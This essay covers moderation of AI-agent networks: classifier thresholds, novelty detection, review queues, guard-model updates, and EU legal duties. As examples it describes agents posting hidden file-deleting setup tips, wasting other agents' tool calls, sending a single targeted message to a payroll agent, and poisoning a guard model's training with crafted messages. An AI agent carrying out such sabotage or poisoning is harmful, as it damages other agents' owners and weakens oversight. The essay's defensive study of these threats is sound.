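If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as having to review an item, the classifier should decline to label an item whenever its most likely label has a probability below 95%.

In moderation, the two kinds of mistake usually have different costs. Let q be the probability that a post is malicious, M the cost of publishing a malicious post, F the cost of blocking a harmless one, and R the cost of a review, including the delay. Publishing costs qM on average and blocking costs (1 − q)F. Comparing each with R gives two thresholds:

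- Publish if q is below R ÷ M.
- Block if q is above 1 − R ÷ F.
- Review anything in between.

With R = 1, M = 100 and F = 20, the platform publishes below 1%, blocks above 95% and reviews the rest.

A system that can't send posts to review needs only one threshold, F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm of a false flag and M is the harm of a miss. At that threshold, publishing and blocking do equal harm on average. Bot-Mod flags an agent at 50%, which is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful. But Al-Lawati and colleagues consider a false flag worse than a miss. If it were twice as bad, and Bot-Mod's probabilities were accurate, the threshold should be 67%.

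### Adding unfamiliarity to the rule

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a classifier can't decide between labels, from novelty rejection, where an item is too unlike the training data. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity because it assumes one of the labels is correct.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a confidence threshold can fail badly when a label is missing. Applied to Bot-Mod, their example would be an agent for which all five listed intents are equally probable. Each intent gets 20% whether the chance of an unlisted intent is 1% or 99%, so any confidence threshold treats both cases the same way.

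A rule for novelty needs two more quantities. Let π be the share of posts with an unlisted malicious intent, and let g be how many times more probable a given post is among those posts than among all others. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this post has such an intent are g × π ÷ (1 − π). If missing one costs M and delaying a harmless post costs D, review is worthwhile when the odds times M exceed D:

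g > (D ÷ M) × (1 − π) ÷ π

Suppose 200 posts in a million have an unlisted malicious intent, and missing one is 500 times as bad as delaying a harmless post. The threshold for g is then about 10. If missing one is only 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 50.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, combine the two reasons for rejection in one score:

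score = expected cost of a wrong listed label + C × g × π ÷ (1 − π)

Here π and g refer to all unlisted items, and C is the extra cost of labelling an unlisted item instead of rejecting it. The classifier rejects an item if its score exceeds the cost of rejecting an item that has a label. Franc and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when all the quantities are known. If there are no unlisted items, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

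In practice, g is hard to estimate. A post's distance from the training data doesn't measure how many times more common such a post is among malicious ones. A platform could estimate g from audited posts, but with 200 cases in a million it would find very few examples. Many platforms will therefore have to start from the number of posts their reviewers can read.

### Finding 200 posts in a million

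Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 200 have an unlisted malicious intent and the rest are harmless. Its detector has 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Sent to review | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted malicious intent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |

About 1.2% of the 10,118 posts in the queue are what the platform is looking for, so reviewers read 84 posts for each one they find. Raising recall from 60% to 100% would increase that share only to 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 11%, even without improving recall.

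If reviewers can handle only 2,000 posts a day and pick them at random from the queue, they will find about 24 of the 120 malicious posts. Raising the threshold until only 2,000 posts qualify works better and requires a false-positive rate of about 0.19%. The effect on recall depends on how well the score separates the two groups. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, recall falls to 38% and reviewers find about 76 malicious posts. Reading the other 8,118 posts would find about 44 more, with more than 180 reviews for each one found. The platform can weigh that workload against the harm one such post does when deciding whether to hire more reviewers.

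*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a fixed rejection rate for situations like this, where nobody can set a precise penalty for declining to classify an item but people can process only so many rejected items. Since traffic varies from day to day, a platform can also rank the queue by score and have reviewers work down from the top.

Listed harms are also rare in real traffic. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The best available classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so roughly one in every 22 tweets in that group would be hateful. Hate speech in that sample is about 15 times as common as the unlisted intents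 in the example, and the classifiers had been trained to recognise it.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review queue ranked by both predicted hatefulness and the attention each tweet had received in its first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, reviewers would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. That conclusion doesn't extend to unlisted intents, because a platform has no classifier trained to rank them, though moderators can still review the most widely seen unfamiliar posts first.

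### Guarantees on false alarms

Conformal methods can limit the false-positive rate without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. The platform first collects n posts that it knows to be ordinary and that its detector wasn't trained on. For each new post, it computes:

p = (1 + number of those n posts that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

The system flags a post if its p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%. At that level, with 999 ordinary posts for comparison, it flags a new post if at most nine of them score at least as high. If the new post is also ordinary, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged.

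This reasoning requires the posts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 posts is equally likely, so no one can tell from the order which post is new. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but posts collected in March may not be exchangeable with posts from April if a new community joined in between.

The guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum for recall. A system that flagged one post in 100 at random would satisfy it too. A 1% limit still allows about 10,000 false alarms a day on the platform in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.19% takes more than 500 ordinary posts for comparison, because with n comparison posts, p can't be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1).

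Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee can fail when some labels have never appeared in the data. In one example, half of all new items have an unseen label, so sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time.

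Their solution is to add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every unseen label, unless a test rules out a new label. The simplest version of the test adapts the Good-Turing estimate:

p = (1 + number of labels seen exactly once) ÷ (n + 1)

A more sensitive version counts only the once-seen items that look at least as familiar as the new item. The method leaves out the joker if p is at or below a chosen level. This limits misses, because the probability that an item has a new label *and* the method leaves out the joker is at most that level. A companion test limits false alarms, in which the method returns only the joker for an item whose label it has already seen.

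When new intents are rare, the method can meet the limit on misses without detecting any of them. In the earlier audit example, 14 intents appeared once among 2,000 malicious items, so p is at most 15 ÷ 2,001, or 0.75%. At a level of 1%, the method therefore never includes the joker and misses every new intent. The guarantee still holds because new intents make up less than 1% of items. Xie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations where new labels were very rare. At a level of 0.2%, the more sensitive version would exclude the joker only if at most three of the 14 once-seen items looked as familiar as the new one.

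In a test on photographs of celebrities, Xie and colleagues' method kept its target coverage of 80% even with small samples, where the standard method fell below it. However, the version that worked best has no guarantee for finite samples. All the guarantees also assume exchangeability, which a malicious operator breaks by choosing an intent because the platform has no label for it.

### What to do with a rejected post

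| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The possible harm is small or easy to undo | Any harm continues until somebody reports it |
| Limit reach | The harm grows with the number of readers | Harmless posters lose part of their audience |
| Ask questions | Somebody can check the answers | The author may lie, and questioning takes time |
| Send to a person | The reviewer can describe a purpose that isn't on the list | Reviewers' time is scarce |
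| Block | A single reader could suffer serious harm | A harmless poster loses the post |

If the platform in the example blocked its whole queue, it would remove 83 harmless posts for every malicious one. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor reason to block a post, but a second sign of danger, such as a command that deletes files, would make the case for blocking much stronger.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of hateful posts to limit exposure while preserving free expression. This could also work against an unfamiliar political campaign, which needs a large audience. It would do less against the destructive setup tip, since even one agent that follows it loses its files. Any limit also needs an expiry date, because 10,118 posts would enter the queue each day and only 2,000 would be reviewed, so the backlog would grow by more than 8,000 posts a day.

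How a platform chooses posts for human review matters too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes systems that send human reviewers only content near the decision threshold. Such a system would never show a reviewer the agent that wastes others' tool calls, because Bot-Mod classified it as organic with 99.2% confidence.

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, sent the items the classifier was least certain about to human reviewers until the gains levelled off, which raised F1 by 5% to 11%. But they simulated the reviewers with the dataset's own labels, so every review was correct. A real reviewer choosing from the same incomplete list of labels would make the same error as the classifier. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to mistakes in their hate-speech test, where three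 ordinary classifiers had an average confidence of 83% to 89% in their wrong labels.

A second model is cheaper than a person, but it can make results worse. Zaera and colleagues varied the share of customer messages that a language model rechecked. Overall F1 fell from 0.831 at the smallest share to 0.748 when an unmodified model rechecked every message, but stayed at about 0.85 at all shares when the model was fine-tuned.

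### When more questions help

Bot-Mod needs about 18 calls to its moderator model for each item. In the example, questioning every author would take about 18 million calls a day, while questioning only those whose posts the detector flagged would take about 183,000. A novelty score could therefore make interrogation practical on a large network.

Asking more questions helps if the answers can lead to a conclusion outside the list. That is possible if the system measures how well any listed intent fits, or if a person reads the answers. If the answers only update the probabilities of five labels, extra questions may just raise the probability of a wrong one, as in the earlier example of the agent flagged for elicitation.

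A question that barely helps a classifier could still be valuable to a human reviewer. Bot-Mod asks the agent for checkable details, and Al-Lawati and colleagues found that leaving this question out made almost no difference to the combined score. But Bot-Mod doesn't open the links that the agent names. A reviewer who opened them might find a script that deletes files and could describe the sabotage without having a label for it.

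Asking fewer questions saves money but adds risk. Lowering the stopping level from 98% to 90% reduced the average from 2.85 questions to 1.81 in familiar communities, and the F1 for the verdict hardly changed. But the tool-call agent reached 94.9% on organic contribution after its first answer, so with the 90% level Bot-Mod would have passed it after one question.

### Who gets flagged for being unusual

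A false-positive rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. A conformal guarantee of 1% limits only the overall rate. It would allow a rate of 0.5% for the 95% of harmless posts written in a familiar style and 10.5% for the other 5%, because the overall rate would still be 1%.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested how a change of language affects moderation when the meaning stays the same. They generated mixed Tamil and English versions of 3,017 English posts, both hateful and harmless. Their system could allow a post, flag it or send it to review, and they had set its thresholds using only English posts.

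| | English | Tamil-English mix |
|---|---|---|
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts wrongly allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

More than a quarter of the posts got a different decision after the change of language. The system caught more hate in the mixed posts, but only because it was more likely to flag any mixed post, hateful or not. The experiment used one language pair and generated text, so the size of the effect may differ for posts that people write. It also tested a hate score rather than a novelty score, but novelty scores that react to unfamiliar wording could easily have the same problem, because mixed-language posts are rare in mostly English training data.

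Profanity can also lead to false positives. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's AutoMod filter, found that nearly 73% of the filter's false positives on one dataset contained profanity. Profanity was common throughout that dataset, so the figure alone doesn't prove that it caused the errors.

Newcomers may face a similar disadvantage because the platform has no earlier posts from them to compare with. Once reviewers have cleared some posts from an unfamiliar community, adding those posts to the reference data should reduce false alarms there.

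A platform can also set a separate threshold for each language or community. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend local thresholds when a confidence score is more accurate for some kinds of item than for others, but note that local thresholds need more data. For example, a group with only 99 reference posts can't have a conformal threshold below 1%. A higher threshold for an unusual group also misses more of that group's harmful posts, so an attacker could choose to post there.

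### What reason can the platform give?

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it difficult to restrict a post just because it looks unfamiliar. Article 17, as adopted in 2022, requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons for restricting content as illegal or against the service's terms. This duty can apply to demotion as well as removal. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision.

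A platform that tells a user only "Our system found your post unusual" has cited neither a law nor a term of service. To act on unlisted harms, the platform therefore needs a rule broad enough to cover them, such as a ban on instructions that damage other users' systems. It can then cite that rule even if its classifier has no matching intent label. For the setup tip, the stated reason could be that the post tells readers to run a command that deletes their files.

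It is less clear how Article 17 applies to a short hold before review, when the platform hasn't yet decided that the post breaks any rule. Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation tools and restrictions, including automated decision-making, in their terms, so the terms should mention such holds. If the platform leaves the post fully visible while it asks questions or waits for a reviewer, it hasn't restricted anything and doesn't owe a statement of reasons.

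A wrong label can also leave a user without an explanation. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its requirement to give reasons, and that covers much ordinary spam. If a platform files an unlisted intent under "spam" and applies the exemption to everything with that label, it may fail to give reasons to someone who is entitled to them. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone, but a user who doesn't know the reason for a decision may still have trouble appealing it.

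## Turning unexplained items into new labels

When several rejected posts turn out to share a purpose, reviewers can give that purpose a label and developers can train the classifier to recognise it. The classifier can then identify later posts of the same kind even when no reviewer has time to read them. Sangfor has published an unusually detailed account of this process, from the first suspicious group of messages to a new version of its guard model.

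### Judging a group of unfamiliar items

Ming and colleagues use Sangfor's novelty score to find unfamiliar conversations, then group them by meaning. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, Sangfor's blue team (the security staff who defend its products) decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. On Moltbook, a run of destructive setup tips would be a new harm, a burst of recipes from a new cooking community would be a harmless change, and posts full of formatting errors would be noise.

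Most new categories still reach the blue team through customers, who know what their own users have no reason to ask.

A person confirms every new category, however it was found, because unfamiliar messages may be harmless. Ming and colleagues also keep this step because it makes the process hard to poison. Without it, anyone able to send 30 similar messages could influence the model's training. For example, a seller could send 30 strange messages that mention a competitor's product, and the guard model might learn to block that product. Sangfor expands each set of about 30 examples into about 4,000, which would also amplify an honest mistake.

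### Writing a definition

After confirming a harm, the blue team describes it and attaches at least 30 real examples. The description for gambling lists coaching in betting strategy, help with stakes and odds, cheating, and encouragement to gamble. It covers texts that advance gambling, but not texts that analyse it for regulators or discourage it, even when they use the same vocabulary.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a similar layout for policies that a model will read: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

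Suppose Moltbook's moderators define sabotage as getting other agents to do something that damages their owners' files or systems while hiding the damage. The near misses might look like this:

| Post | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "speed-up" command that also deletes the reader's documents | Sabotage | The post hides the damage |
| A command that deletes old build files, and says so | Not sabotage | The reader knows what it does and may want it |
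| A warning that quotes a destructive command | Not sabotage | The author wants readers to avoid it |
| A tip with a typing error that deletes the wrong folder | Human review | The damage is real, but the author may not have intended it |
| Advice to check every search result with five paid calls | Not sabotage | It wastes money but damages no files |

The last row describes the tool-call agent from the earlier example, whose intent would still have no label. The moderators could widen "damage" to include running up bills, or write a separate label. Working through near misses raises such questions before the classifier has to label similar cases.

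### Sangfor's update, step by step

1. **Generate examples.** Three language models imitate the confirmed examples and write about 4,000 new ones. About half are harmful and half harmless, in both Chinese and English. For a new category, every harmless example is on the same subject as the harmful ones. With unrelated harmless examples, the guard model could score well simply by flagging every mention of gambling.
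2. **Check the labels.** A language model compares each example with the blue team's boundary. Among the harmful examples it looks for anti-gambling warnings, and among the harmless ones it looks for betting guides written as neutral analysis.
3. **Select the useful ones.** The current guard model judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the model gets wrong at least once or judges with an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It then adds a smaller number of easy examples.
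4. **Train.** Sangfor trains a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from every round so far. If a round goes badly, the company can discard that version and keep the old one.
5. **Re-test.** The new version goes live if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. An F1 below 90 sends the process back to the first step. Anything in between leads to extra training, and after a second failure people take over.

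The third step works better when it includes some easy examples. When Ming and colleagues trained only on the difficult gambling examples, F1 was 90.06 and the model wrongly flagged 8.77% of harmless requests. Adding some easy examples raised F1 to 98.61 and cut the false-positive rate to 1.50%. Training on all 4,000 examples gave an F1 of 97.32, so the selection mainly saves training time.

The blue team spends about 2 hours confirming a threat and preparing the description. Generation takes about 5 hours, checking and selection 3, and training 6, bringing the total to 16. The longest updates need about 8 more hours of training, for a total of 24. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours. These times leave out the period before anyone noticed the threat, which may be much longer. Ming and colleagues say that release reviews now help determine how quickly updates are released.

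Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 threats. The blue team had previously closed three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the blue team took over after two failed attempts.

### How far to trust the re-test

The updated versions did well on their new harms. F1 for dangerous safety advice rose from 60.96 before the first update to 99.21, and the scores for both this category and gambling stayed above 98 through the later updates. However, Sangfor drew the test items for each new category from the same production traffic as the original examples. The scores show that the model learned these harms as Sangfor's customers encountered them, but other people may express the same harms differently.

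The rule for earlier threats compares each new version only with the one just before it, so a score could fall from 98 to 93 in one round and to 88 in the next without stopping either release. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this slow decline. The rule also covers only threats from earlier rounds. After the gambling update, the score on OpenAI's public moderation benchmark fell from 77.75 to 73.76, then recovered to 76.95 in the next version. A platform should also re-test on ordinary harmless traffic, where a new label often causes false alarms.

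Sangfor's new harms already fell within its ten broad categories, so the company had to train the model on new examples but didn't have to change the list of categories. Bot-Mod would need more changes. To add a sabotage label, its developers would have to reverse the steps for hiding a label by writing a saboteur persona and refitting the system with training agents that commit sabotage. Sangfor's process couldn't produce interrogations of these agents, because it handles only single requests and single exchanges.

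### What a minimum group size misses

A minimum group size of 30 keeps one-off oddities away from busy reviewers, but it delays the discovery of rare harms. Suppose five sabotage tips appear on a network each day and the novelty score flags two of them. The group reaches 30 after 15 days. If whoever posts the tips spreads them evenly across four subjects, and the system groups each subject separately, each group takes about 60 days to reach 30. If the platform also clears old items from its queue every month, none of the groups reaches 30.

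A targeted attack may never produce a second example. An agent could send a single message to the agent that runs a particular company's payroll, and that message could do more harm than 30 careless posts. Even if a customer reports it, Sangfor's process needs at least 30 examples before it can generate more.

A platform can lower the minimum group size for dangerous content, so that a single post with a hidden destructive command goes straight to a human reviewer. It can also keep small groups of posts for several months instead of deleting them. Counting accounts as well as posts makes it harder for one operator to reach the minimum alone by sending 30 copies of a message.

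### Grouping ordinary traffic

Sangfor's grouping covers only conversations that look unfamiliar, so it misses new harms in familiar wording. Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, groups a sample of ordinary conversations without preset labels. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

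The main advantage of grouping conversations is that it can reveal patterns no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam. Another group of conversations led them to accounts reselling access to Claude. Facebook's moderators, who judged Stop the Steal groups one at a time, had no comparable view of the whole movement.

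Clio can also show where an existing classifier fails. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

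It is less clear how often Clio finds a harm nobody had thought of. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used it to look for unknown risks in conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned.

Clio is also a poor tool for finding rare harms. Its ordinary runs protect privacy by discarding small groups, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of groups with fewer than 50 chats. Its safety runs keep these groups, but Tamkin and colleagues still say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. One reason may be that Clio groups items using k-means, which puts each item in the group with the nearest centre. Like a closed classifier, it must place an item even when no group fits. A single destructive setup tip would probably end up in a large group of coding advice, under a title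 that describes the honest posts.

### Searching outside reports

Customers and traffic analysis reveal a harm only after it has reached the platform. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead searches research papers and security reports for threats to AI agents. For each threat, it notes the kind of harm, the method of attack and the reason an agent might fail to stop it. It turns these notes into tasks, runs them on an OpenClaw agent and logs everything the agent does. It then trains a guard model on the complete logs, because a sequence of steps can be harmful even when each step looks harmless. The guard model's mistakes on a separate set of generated logs guide the next search.

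Three guard models trained this way averaged 82.38% accuracy on the AgentHazard benchmark, with OpenClaw running on GPT-5.5, compared with 38.79% for seven existing guard models. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the published rates imply that 195 of the 263 test records were unsafe, so flagging everything would have been 74% accurate. The version built on Llama Guard caught 181 of the unsafe records but also wrongly flagged 32 of the 68 safe ones.

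The comparison also doesn't show how much the search contributed. Most of the existing guard models had been trained on prompts and replies, so they might have improved just as much from training on records of agents' actions for already well-known threats. A direct test would stop the search at a set date and check how many of the threats reported afterwards were already on the list.

An outside search is still useful to a new platform, which has little traffic of its own to learn from. Moltbook's moderators could have written a sabotage label based on published attacks on other agents before anyone posted a destructive tip. But a search can only find threats that someone has already described publicly.

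### Letting a model suggest the name

ProGuard suggests a name when no listed category fits, and Yu and colleagues score that name by comparing it with synonyms for the deleted category. An exact match with a synonym scores 100, and a name whose similarity to the closest synonym is 0.85 scores at least 50. A name can score zero if that similarity is below 0.70.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-3B | ProGuard-7B |
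|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 15.84 | 0.61 | 23.08 | 20.28 |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 36.45 | 8.87 | 28.31 | 29.05 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 4.88 | 0.25 | 10.07 | 16.01 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 13.28 | 0.71 | 5.31 | 5.98 |
| ProGuard's own list (text) | 11.26 | 0.12 | 32.94 | 32.59 |
| ProGuard's own list (text with images) | 4.43 | 0.00 | 20.89 | 26.86 |
| ProGuard's own list (images) | 4.57 | 0.02 | 25.95 | 18.76 |

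ProGuard-7B averages 17.8 on the four outside lists and Gemini averages 17.6, so training on incomplete lists gave ProGuard almost no overall advantage in naming. ProGuard clearly leads on its own list, where training had rewarded it for names close to those same synonyms.

Both averages are low, but the task is harder than it needs to be because ProGuard names a category from a single item. A platform that has already found a group of items can show a model many examples and ask what they have in common. A reviewer should still read the group before accepting the name. A name such as "risky setup advice" could describe sabotage, careless mistakes or honest tips for experts, and each calls for a different response.

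### Guard models that read their policy

Some guard models take a written policy as input along with each post, so an operator can add a label by writing a paragraph. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which reason through the policy before they answer. OpenAI recommends them for emerging harms and for cases with too few examples to train a classifier. Sabotage on Moltbook would fit both cases, and moderators could add a rule for it without waiting for 30 examples.

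A harm that nobody has written down is still missing from the rules, and *SingGuard* states that its model may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it. A broad final rule against getting agents to harm their owners would catch more, but with less detail.

Models also follow new rules imperfectly. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports two tests that developers ran on their guard model of the same name, one where the operator added new rules for an online shop and one where the operator widened or narrowed existing categories.

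| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | New rules: F1 | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision | Changed categories: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

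All four models did worse when the categories changed, because between a third and a half of their flags were wrong. The tests used different material, so the kind of change may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a moderator who wants to cover sabotage should probably add a new rule before broadening the definition of elicitation. With reasoning switched on, the general-purpose Qwen models performed about as well as the specialised guard model.

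SingGuard also makes many errors. When the rules changed at run time, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model of similar size.

Training on the operator's own policy still makes a large difference. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that the games platform Roblox built to work with unfamiliar lists of harms. On a benchmark based on Roblox's own 25 categories, the model's F1 was 79.6%. A version trained only on public data, without the examples Roblox had generated from its policy, scored 20.3%. Removing those examples cut the training set by almost half, but the loss of data is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because the same version lost at most 2.5 points on several public benchmarks.

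Cost is another limitation. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To save money, it first runs small classifiers to find content in known areas of concern, such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to the model that reads the policy. A platform that copies this design could add a perfect rule against sabotage and see no effect, because the classifiers might never pass on a setup tip. The platform would also need to send the policy-reading model a random sample of posts the classifiers didn't select.

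OpenAI finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A written rule is therefore a sensible first response to a new harm, and the posts it catches can later help train a dedicated classifier.

### Describing the intent before choosing a rule

A moderation system could also work like the audit described earlier, writing down what each poster seems to want before comparing that description with the rules. For the destructive setup tip, the description might be "gets other agents to run a command that deletes their files". If no rule matches, the system can still show a reviewer an accurate description of the post.

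Saved descriptions would also help a platform find earlier cases when it adds a rule. For example, if it adopted a sabotage rule in May, it could search the descriptions saved since March. Grouping posts by their described purpose may also be more useful than grouping them by their content, because a coding tip and a recipe have little in common even if both hide a destructive command.

Current guard models come close to this design, but they judge content before explaining or summarising it. *YuFeng-XGuard* is meant to separate what a text implies from what a product should block, but it chooses a category before explaining it. In its slowest mode, *SingGuard* gives an initial verdict, then summarises the content and checks it against the rules. The *SingGuard* paper reports that the later reasoning could end up justifying the initial verdict, and it describes a change to the training to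 reduce this effect. A system that describes posts first should therefore keep both the verdict and the list of labels out of the describing model's prompt.

No rule will correct every wrong description. If the model writes only "shares a setup tip", the record omits the deleted files, and every later step will treat the post as harmless. Asking what would happen to a reader who followed the advice should help, because it draws attention to the command. Concealed purposes are harder to identify. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't reliably determine a user's intentions, especially if someone spreads a harmful project over several requests. Stored guesses about people's motives are also sensitive, so a platform would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

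Testers could compare this design with a closed classifier by hiding the sabotage label. A model would describe posts by saboteurs and honest agents, and reviewers would try to pick out the saboteurs from the descriptions alone.

### How long should the list be?

Each new label closes a gap, but a long list is harder to use, partly because it lowers Bot-Mod's starting estimate that an agent is honest. In an earlier example, a raw probability of 99% for organic contribution became a starting value of 33%. With a fifth malicious label and the same settings, that value would fall to 29%. With 74 malicious labels, one for each class of activity in *When Agents Talk*, it would fall to about 4%, and an honest agent would be rated almost certainly malicious before the interrogation began. Refitting the temperature could correct this, but the developers would need training agents for all the new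 labels.

Long written policies cause similar trouble. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard suggests keeping a policy to 400 to 600 tokens, but says the model can give reasonable results at about 10,000. Twenty labels at 500 tokens each would reach that length. The guide also reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy as operators add policies to the same prompt.

Narrow labels overlap, and each has few examples. Roblox has separate categories for independent advertisement publishing, prohibited advertising practices and promotional offers. Its public benchmark contains four examples of the first, three of the second and none of the third, so it is almost no use for testing whether a model can tell them apart.

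*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a way to train a classifier on detailed subcategories without giving it thousands of output labels. Its developers divided 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories and used them to generate training examples, but the finished model has only 75 labels, and users see a verdict of safe or unsafe with a broad category. The developers list thin coverage, inconsistent boundaries and labelling errors as the risks of such a fine division. To keep the boundaries clear, they pair each harmful subcategory with the legitimate use that people are most likely to confuse with it, such as arson with fire investigation.

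A separate label is worth having when moderators would respond to it differently. After elicitation, a platform may need to tell owners to change their passwords, while after sabotage it has to stop agents from running a command and help owners recover files. Two styles of hidden advertising that both lead to removal can share a label, and a note can record the difference.

Disagreement between annotators can show where the list of labels needs revision. Yu and colleagues had three models sort each harmful item into one of 28 narrow categories, and discarded the roughly 7% on which all three disagreed. That is reasonable for building a clean training set, but some of those items may have been difficult because no category fitted. A platform that wants to find missing labels should have people read such items before discarding them.
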